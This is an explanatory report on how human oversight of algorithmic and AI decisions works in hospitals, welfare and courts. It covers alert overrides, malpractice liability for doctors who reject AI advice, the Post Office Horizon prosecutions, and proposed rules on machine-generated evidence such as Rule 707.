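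If 95 of every 100 alerts are correct, an obstacle to overriding them is worthwhile unless obeying a wrong alert is more than 19 times as bad as ignoring a correct one. If only 20 are correct, the obstacle does harm unless ignoring a correct alert is at least four times as bad as obeying a wrong one. A hospital should therefore not put the same obstacle on every alert. It also needs a fast way to bypass the obstacle in urgent cases, such as a pharmacist who can release the drug at once.

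UC Davis could defend its rule on similar grounds, since untreated sepsis can kill within hours and a blood test is usually a small burden. The threat of discipline is harder to defend, because a nurse who is right to doubt an alert may be afraid to ask a doctor about it.

### Laws that protect the override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, welfare and policing, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers training, authority and support. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027.

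Article 14 gives people the power to override but does not directly limit the burdens they may face for using it. An employer could teach its staff about automation bias, give them a button that reverses the output, and still require a written explanation each time they press it. The requirement to give overseers support might count against such a rule, but courts have not yet decided how much support is enough.

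The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with blame more directly. It covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which use software to assign work and suspend workers' accounts. These companies must employ enough people to oversee the software and give them the authority to override its decisions. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these people for doing that job. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, this reduces the extra loss from an override that goes wrong. The directive doesn't reduce the paperwork, and because it applies only to platforms, it doesn't help nurses or caseworkers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

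American rules on health insurance focus on who makes the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review claims, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona goes further. Before denying a claim, a medical director must exercise independent judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Both laws make it harder to refuse care than to approve it, which puts the extra work on the insurer rather than the patient.

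A doctor can sign a decision without having thought about the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files. A law that requires a human decision would do little in such a case unless regulators also check how long reviewers spend and what they read.

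### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, thinks that laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty or controversial algorithms, since a human is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency can then blame the person overseeing the algorithm.

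His first objection is too sweeping. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County had their own sources of information and made up for many faulty scores, though they did less well where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Oversight seems to depend on whether operators have their own evidence, enough time and permission to use it. Article 14 and the Platform Work Directive could help operators get permission, but can't supply the evidence.

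In defending its IPIC tool, the Home Office stressed that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant. The regulator repeated this assurance in a ruling that let the department keep parts of the tool's documents secret. The regulator based the ruling on whether disclosure would help people evade immigration controls, not on human review. But the assurance made the tool sound safer without any evidence that reviewers catch its mistakes.

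Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify having one at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. A democratic body would then decide whether to approve it. This would be expensive for simple tools, and an experiment may not predict how tired staff behave two years later. But agencies could often test oversight cheaply by slipping known errors into a trial run and counting how many the staff catch. The Home Office already checks IPIC every year by examining a random sample of data from a feature or rule, which could reveal a faulty rule but not whether a caseworker would notice one.

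## Legal blame for professionals who reject the advice

A nurse who overrides an alert may face discipline from her employer. A doctor who overrides one can also face a lawsuit if the patient is harmed, and the patient's lawyer can use the alert as evidence against her.

### What the patient has to prove

In an American malpractice case, the patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. German law requires much the same and also generally puts the burden of proof on the patient, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

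A doctor breaches her duty if her work falls below the standard of care. Courts traditionally based this standard on custom, meaning what other doctors normally do, but many now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. Neither test requires her to be right. Competent radiologists miss some tumours, so a missed tumour doesn't by itself prove negligence. In the United States, each side hires medical experts, and a lay jury often chooses between them. German judges routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

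Diagnostic software can give a patient's lawyer evidence against a radiologist who disagreed with it. Suppose a radiologist reads a brain scan as normal and a bleed turns up the next day. Without software, the patient needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and the defence will reply that it is obvious only in hindsight. If the hospital's records show that software flagged the scan that night, the lawyer can argue that the bleed was visible at the time and that the radiologist dismissed a warning. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if a doctor disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you."

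The flag is relevant evidence, but it can mislead a jury. By the trial, everyone knows the bleed was real. The radiologist knew only that the software had flagged the scan, and it may have flagged dozens of healthy patients that week.

AI may also change the standard of care. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that this is very likely, though it will happen gradually and in some specialties before others. Once most radiologists rely on AI, one who ignores it may also be departing from customary practice.

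### The four possible outcomes

A doctor can follow or reject advice that turns out to be right or wrong. Her legal risk is different in each case.

| Doctor's decision | The advice was | Likely result for the patient | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Right | Good | Usually nobody |
| Followed | Wrong | Harm | The doctor, and possibly the hospital or developer |
| Rejected | Right | Harm | Mainly the doctor, with the advice as evidence against her |
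| Rejected | Wrong | Good | Usually nobody |

Patients rarely sue over a good result, so courts hardly ever see the cases in which a doctor was right to reject an algorithm's advice. If she rejects the advice 100 times and is right 95 times, lawyers will examine at most the other five cases. A hospital that records these decisions could offer the 95 correct ones as evidence of her judgement, though a judge might not allow it.

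### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how jurors react to a rejected flag. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In the version that 652 participants read, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. According to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. Answering "no" counted as siding with the patient.

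Participants read one of five versions of their case. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In two others, an AI either also missed the abnormality or correctly flagged it. The last two added an error rate to these AI results. When the AI missed the abnormality, participants learned that only 1 percent of the scans it cleared were abnormal. When it flagged the abnormality, they learned that half of its flags were wrong.

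When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 percent in the cancer case. When there was no AI, or the AI had also missed the abnormality, 50 to 56 percent sided with the patient in the bleed case and 64 to 65 percent in the cancer case. The differences between having no AI and having one that agreed with the radiologist were not significant. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave her little protection, and one that disagreed made her position worse. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all.

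Telling people the AI's error rates reduced the blame on the radiologist. Among those who learned that the AI had missed the abnormality but rarely made such mistakes, only 34.0 percent sided with the patient in the bleed case and 56.4 percent in the cancer case. They may have reasoned that an abnormality must be hard to see if such accurate software missed it. People also blamed the radiologist less for rejecting a flag when they knew that half of the AI's flags were wrong.

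That second figure is a weaker excuse than it sounds. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of a later study using the brain bleed case, adds that the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is very dangerous for someone with a bleed. If half of the flags are right, a flagged patient has a 50 percent chance of a bleed. In the earlier worked example, the clinician's judgement that a patient is healthy has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, which would lower that chance only to 18 percent. Withholding t-PA can also do serious harm if a clot is causing the stroke, so a jury would need to know how much harm each mistake does as well as how often the software errs.

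Bernstein's team published the later study in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards, and missed the bleed both times. Nearly 75 percent of those who read the first version thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 percent of those who read the second. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

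The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study. Reading the scan first may therefore remove most of the extra blame for rejecting a flag, although this compares two separate groups of people. Reading twice gives jurors some evidence that the radiologist formed an independent view and then reconsidered it. But the study doesn't show that it catches more bleeds, and a busy department may not have time for it. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

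### Following the advice or giving standard care

An AI may also recommend an unusual treatment. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would punish doctors who followed such advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Their final sample was 1,356 American adults, after they excluded people who had failed comprehension checks or had other problems.

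Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant less blame. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Americans, German laypeople and German physicians, with the physicians standing in for court-appointed experts.

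| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German laypeople, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points to the doctor's rating, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Following the AI's advice thus mattered nearly twice as much to these participants as following standard care. By 2023, the two effects among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues say, but the penalty for rejecting the advice was about a third as large as in 2020. Americans may have learned more about AI's mistakes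 in those three years, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

Both papers conclude that malpractice law does not have to stop doctors from using AI, but this is less reassuring for a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong. In all four samples, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation and gave an unusual dose. Doctors had more freedom to reject an unusual recommendation. In the later experiment, none of the three groups rated a doctor who did so significantly differently from one who accepted it.

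Tobia's experiment had no group in which the doctor worked without AI, so it can't show whether accepting advice protects a doctor from blame or rejecting it exposes her to more. Bernstein's results suggest that the difference comes mostly from rejecting the advice, at least for missed diagnoses.

Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely she is to harm the patient. Suppose that when a patient is harmed, she has a 50 percent chance of being held liable if she followed the advice and a 75 percent chance if she rejected it. If following the advice harms 10 percent of patients and rejecting it harms 4 percent, her risk of liability is 5 percent if she follows it and 3 percent if she rejects it, so rejecting it is safer for both her and her patients. But if rejecting it harms 8 percent of patients, her risk is 6 percent, which is higher than if she had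 followed the advice, even though fewer patients are harmed. With these chances of liability, rejecting the advice increases her legal risk whenever it reduces harm by less than a third.

### From mock jurors to verdicts

The participants in these experiments read a short description by themselves, heard no expert witnesses and did not have to persuade eleven other people. The share who blamed the doctor is therefore a poor guide to how often patients would win at trial. The differences between versions are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random, but a real trial could make those differences larger or smaller. Experts might explain the software's error rate, which lowered blame in Bernstein's study. But if 73 percent of people lean towards the patient, about nine jurors in twelve would start out on the patient's side, compared with about seven if the radiologist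 had no AI.

Most malpractice cases settle, so a flag may mainly affect negotiations. If both sides expected a $1 million award if the patient won, and took the brain bleed percentages as the chance of winning, a rejected flag would raise the claim's value from $563,000 to $729,000.

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that experts say there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice in fields like radiology. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That ruling concerned the developer, and apparently no court has yet settled what a doctor who rejects a correct flag owes the patient.

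### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A radiologist who is fairly sure that an AI's flag is wrong might still order another scan, because the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost. Bernstein and Baird both expect AI to encourage defensive medicine.

Suppose a doctor would normally reject 455 of an algorithm's flags in a year, and five of those patients are ill. If she instead orders a follow-up scan for each one, she orders 91 scans for every ill patient. That many scans may be worthwhile to find a brain bleed, which can kill within hours, but they are harder to justify if they lead to biopsies of harmless lumps. Counting the extra scans therefore wouldn't show how much of the testing was wasteful.

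So far, there is more evidence that doctors worry about legal blame for rejecting an AI's advice than that they order more tests because of it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study about psychiatry, doctors feared legal trouble if they departed from an AI's recommendation. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" The Kentucky bail decisions suggest that fear of blame can change what professionals do, but judges face different pressures from doctors. A better test would compare how often doctors order follow-up scans before and after hospitals install the same software, in states with strict and lenient malpractice laws.

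Legal pressure to accept automated advice could help some patients, since clinicians often reject good advice. But it would also push clinicians to follow bad software if juries never learn how often the software is wrong.

### Shifting the blame from doctors

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

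Researchers at Johns Hopkins University made a similar argument about medicine in 2025. They wrote that people see doctors as controlling the technology, and so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator." Bettelheim reports that they observed people consistently seeing physicians as more liable than software vendors, health systems or regulators.

Sometimes the person closest to the failure deserves the blame, as when a radiologist who had a real chance to prevent harm dismisses the software's flag without looking at the scan. Elish's argument that people are blamed for failures of automated systems they had little control over is more convincing if the radiologist had to use the software, had seconds to respond and couldn't find out how often its flags were wrong.

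Contracts can increase the doctor's share of the risk. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026), a website for clinicians, criticises companies whose terms put all the risk of a model's mistakes on clinicians. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, has proposed dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which oblige one party to cover another's legal losses.

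In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Developers and vendors would be liable instead. A hospital or insurer that required doctors to use a product would be responsible for any harm the product caused. The AMA gives the example of an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check. It also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

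The shield would mainly protect doctors who follow wrong advice. In Bernstein's cases the AI was right and the radiologist rejected it, so it would be hard to argue that the product injured the patient. Protecting only doctors who follow advice could increase the pressure to agree with it. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by counting a documented, reasoned override as an intended use of the product. The performance data the AMA demands might help doctors who override the AI more than the shield would, since Bernstein's participants blamed radiologists less when they knew the error rates.

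Developers are likely to object that they can't examine the patient and that doctors make the final decision. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has already urged the Food and Drug Administration not to impose monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Patients may object that the shield would take away the defendant they can most easily sue. To win against a developer, they might have to prove a fault inside an opaque model, and the developer might rely on its licence agreement, as in Alabama.

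The European Union is making claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.

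The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one if the patient shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, and a doctor's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what it owes the patient.

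The directive will mostly help patients whose doctors followed wrong advice. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the patient will usually have to sue the radiologist or the hospital for negligence under national law. The patient might argue that the software was defective because it produced so many false alarms that doctors stopped believing it, but would still have to show that the false alarms led the radiologist to dismiss the flag. The directive's disclosure rules apply only to product liability claims, so a radiologist sued for negligence can't use them to obtain the software's error rate.

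## How courts test evidence produced by computers

Courts have few ways of testing a computer's output when it is used as evidence in a trial. Over centuries, lawyers have developed ways of exposing witnesses who lie, forget or guess, but most of these only work on people. The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that if a jury has to trust what a machine reports, the machine's credibility matters as much as a witness's. Yet courts tend to treat the output as a physical object, or as the words of whoever built or ran the machine.

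### What witnesses go through and machines don't

An eyewitness swears to tell the truth and can go to prison for lying. The other side's lawyer can question her in front of the jury and bring up earlier statements that contradict her testimony. If she made her statement outside court, the rule against hearsay may keep it out, because the lawyer can't cross-examine her about it. An expert witness is subject to the same rules and, in American federal courts, must also use a reliable method.

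| Safeguard | Eyewitness | Expert | Machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross-examination | Yes | Yes | Only of people who built, ran or interpret the machine |
| Hearsay rule | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Usually not, since only people make "statements" |
| Proof of a reliable method | No | Yes, in US federal courts | Often only if an expert presents the output |
| Earlier mistakes | The other side can raise them | The other side can raise them | Only if somebody hands over the records |

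A 2015 American appeal, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, concerned the hearsay rule. The defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin on the United States side, at coordinates an agent had recorded. The judges held that a pin placed by the program wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the claim. They said that concerns about malfunctions should be addressed under the rules of authentication, which require a party to show that an item is what the party says it is.

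Authenticating computer evidence can be quick. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, discusses the federal rule that lets a party authenticate an output by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results. Since 2017, a party has also been able to use a qualified person's written certificate instead of calling a witness. *How two new rules for self-authentication will save you time and money* gives the example of proving that somebody plugged a USB device into a computer. This is sensible when nobody disputes the record, but a certificate is a poor substitute for an investigation when somebody does.

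Roth did not think that putting programmers in the witness box would solve the problem, since they may not know why their program gave a particular answer. Letting the other side run the program on different inputs and see its past errors would often be more useful. In a New York murder case that ended in 2016, two programs analysed the same DNA sample. One found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, while the other found evidence against him. Comparing the results revealed a problem that questioning witnesses about either program might have missed.

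### The English presumption of reliability

English law once put the burden of proof on whoever relied on computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if that party met two conditions. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

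In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills had been working. The witness had to be familiar with the system but did not need to be a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section missed the main cause of wrong output, which was people entering wrong information. It also pointed out that someone who receives a printout from another organisation may have no idea how that organisation's computer was running. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the criminal courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

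According to the Ministry, a defendant can overcome the presumption by showing only that the software *may* not have been working correctly. The burden then moves to whoever relies on the software. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But a defendant needs some evidence to raise even a small doubt about software, and the organisation that runs it usually holds that evidence.

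If a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate, but the law presumes that the computer processed it correctly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the civil courts' equivalent of section 69 was repealed in 1995, but that no presumption of reliability was introduced in its place.

### The Post Office prosecutions

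In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran. Mayer Brown reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, on evidence from Horizon.

A case usually began when a subpostmaster counted less cash in her branch than Horizon had calculated should be there. The Post Office expected her to make up the shortfall, and many subpostmasters used their savings to do so. She also had to declare that the accounts balanced before she could start the next accounting period. If she signed a figure she knew to be untrue, the Post Office could prosecute her for false accounting.

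The Post Office, which brought many of these prosecutions itself, could then charge her with theft or false accounting. Under the presumption, it didn't have to begin by proving that Horizon worked. She needed evidence of a fault, but she could see only her own branch's figures, while Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and a log of known errors. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to try to avoid a theft conviction, so no jury considered whether the money was really missing.

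Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in 2010, accused of stealing more than £74,000. The jury convicted her even though she had her own computer expert. Her lawyers could not get all the Horizon records they asked for, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. According to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, Lord Arbuthnot, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant.

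A shortfall can be weak evidence of theft even if the software is nearly always right. Imagine 10,000 branches that each produce 12 sets of accounts a year, or 120,000 in total. If the software wrongly shows a large shortfall in one set out of 2,000, there will be 60 false shortfalls a year. If there are also 40 real thefts, 60 percent of the shortfalls are software errors, even though 99.95 percent of the accounts are free of this error. A court that presumes the computer was "working correctly" could easily mistake one of these errors for theft. A subpostmaster who sees only one shortfall can't do this calculation. Many subpostmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having problems.

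Led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that the original version was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. Hardly any defendant could have fought the Post Office alone. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that it had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

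In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. The judges said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof." It had treated a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a real loss and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred.

### Was the presumption to blame?

The government's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledges the limits of the presumption, but also blames the convictions on deliberate failures of disclosure. Prosecutors already had a legal duty to hand over material that might undermine their case. Misra's lawyers could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had told them everything that it and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's bugs. The Court of Appeal's judgment supports the government's emphasis on disclosure, since it relied heavily on failures of investigation and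 disclosure.

The dates also support this. Lord Beamish told the Lords about a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. She was convicted anyway, and learned only in February 2026 that her conviction had been overturned. He also described the cases involving Capture, a floppy-disk program that the Post Office used before Horizon. The old law would not necessarily have stopped the Horizon prosecutions either, because if a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills, a Fujitsu engineer could presumably have vouched for Horizon.

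But the presumption made it easier to get away with poor disclosure. When neither side has evidence about the software, the prosecutor wins the point under the presumption but would have lost it under section 69. A prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon was working would have had a reason to ask Fujitsu about known errors, and somebody would have had to answer. Moving the burden of proof would have helped, though probably not enough without access to the error logs. Better disclosure alone may also not be enough, because a defendant may not know which records to ask for.

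### Attempts to change English law

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

Breathalysers are an odd fit for that second group, because they calculate an alcohol level from a physical measurement rather than recording what is already there, as a camera does. American defendants have gone to court to examine the code that does this calculation. A better reason to treat breathalysers differently is that Britain requires the police to use types of device that the government has approved.

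In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Hansard). JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a legal reform group, also supported the change and warned about AI and deepfakes.

The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants." But she said that the amendment would also cover text messages, vehicle records, doctors' records and criminal records, and so could bring the courts "to a standstill." Earlier ministers had raised similar objections. Levitt saw a stronger case for changing the rule where a conviction depends solely or mainly on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron had already argued in the debate that if computer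 evidence is everywhere, it is all the more important for the law to control it. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

She returned in March with a version that dealt with much of Levitt's objection. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. For example, nobody would have had to prove that a text message was reliable if both sides accepted it.

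Levitt had meanwhile sent Lord Arbuthnot a letter comparing other countries' rules on such evidence, and Hansard records his summary of it. French courts want proof that digital evidence is reliable and that nobody has altered it. German courts accept a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests, and Indian law sets a strict procedure for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal courts had continued to function.

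That is a good answer to the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the foreign rules catch faulty software. India's process relies on a certificate about the computer and how it was operating, much like section 69. An official could honestly sign such a certificate for a system with an undiscovered bug.

After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot believed that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than through the bill. Chakrabarti also withdrew her second amendment, saying that the difficulty would lie in the details of the rules and of guidance for prosecutors. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that the government had already had enough time, according to Hansard.

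Procedure rules could help a lot by requiring prosecutors to hand over error logs early. They probably could not abolish the presumption that computers work correctly, since it is part of the common law. Kidron asked how anyone affected by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Rules could address this problem by specifying which records a defendant should get.

According to UK Parliament, the bill became law on 8 May 2026 without Chakrabarti's clause. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 20 March, ten days after the Lords debate, contain no discussion of computer evidence. The committee spent most of that meeting on a wider review of the criminal courts. On 29 June it made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which mostly came into force on 5 October and leave the presumption unchanged.

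### America's proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. But a party might avoid this test by presenting a program's output without an expert.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) says the committee spent three years studying whether the existing rules could deal with AI. The legal blogger Bexis (2025) quotes one worry from the committee's papers, that a program's unreliability could be "buried in the program and difficult to detect." The committee proposed a new Rule 707. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same evidence, the judge could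 admit it only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

This would put the burden on whoever relies on the machine, the opposite of the English presumption. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) suggested that a judge might ask what data the developers trained a system on, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the other side and independent researchers had enough access to examine it. For example, a face recognition program that did well on passport photographs might still be unreliable on dark security footage.

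An early version would also have exempted "routinely relied upon commercial software." Horizon might well have qualified, since the Post Office relied on it every day. The committee was wise to drop that exemption from the draft it published in August 2025, because people can rely on a program for years without checking whether it is accurate.

The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure published the draft in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) and invited comments until February 2026. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, objected that the term "machine-generated" was far too broad for a rule that had begun as a response to machine learning. It did not think exempting simple instruments would fix the problem. The law firm DiCello Levitt supported the committee's aim but wanted more safeguards and clearer wording.

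Thomas Allman, a former general counsel, thought the proposal was premature and doubted that parties would routinely offer AI output without an expert (*Summary of Allman Testimony regarding Proposed FRE 707*, 2026). He preferred a separate rule that was narrower but much stricter than the committee's. It would presume that unreliable black-box evidence is inadmissible unless there was good cause to admit it.

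Rule 707 would also bind defendants. A defendant who wanted to use software to show that a video had been altered would have to prove that the software was reliable, and might not have the money to test it. The state can usually afford testing more easily, so the same rule could be harder on defendants. According to Bexis, the committee planned to work with its civil counterpart on access to source code and trade secrets, and that may matter as much as the rule.

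*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records that the committee reviewed the proposed federal Rule 707 on 7 May 2026 and sent it back for further study instead of moving it on to adoption. Utah's own Rule 707 had already taken effect on 6 March 2026.

### A secret score at sentencing

Rules about admitting evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing in American courts, so an authentication rule or a rule like 707 might not help a defendant there. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide what protection the defendant should have instead.

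Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked the car to a shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. The company behind COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how it had weighed his answers. He argued that this kept him from checking whether the information used to sentence him was accurate.

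The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the questions and answers listed in his report, and could argue that other factors showed the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. But the court held that a risk score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders.

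Checking the answers is useful, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the formula. Suppose COMPAS had counted every arrest twice. Loomis could have confirmed that each arrest on the list was real and still received a score far too high. To find that error, he would have needed the formula or a chance to run the program with different answers.

The warnings have a similar weakness. A judge who reads them learns to be cautious, but not whether this score is too high or by how much, so she may discount accurate scores along with wrong ones. The state could have fixed the lack of local validation by studying how many Wisconsin defendants with each score had reoffended, and that study would have been more useful than a warning that none existed.

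### How much proof to ask for

Levitt is right that courts can't investigate every computer. Suppose they see 10,000 computer-produced exhibits a year, and it takes 20 hours to prove that the system behind each one was working. Requiring that proof for every exhibit would take 200,000 hours. Requiring it only for disputed exhibits would take 2,000 hours if 1 percent were disputed.

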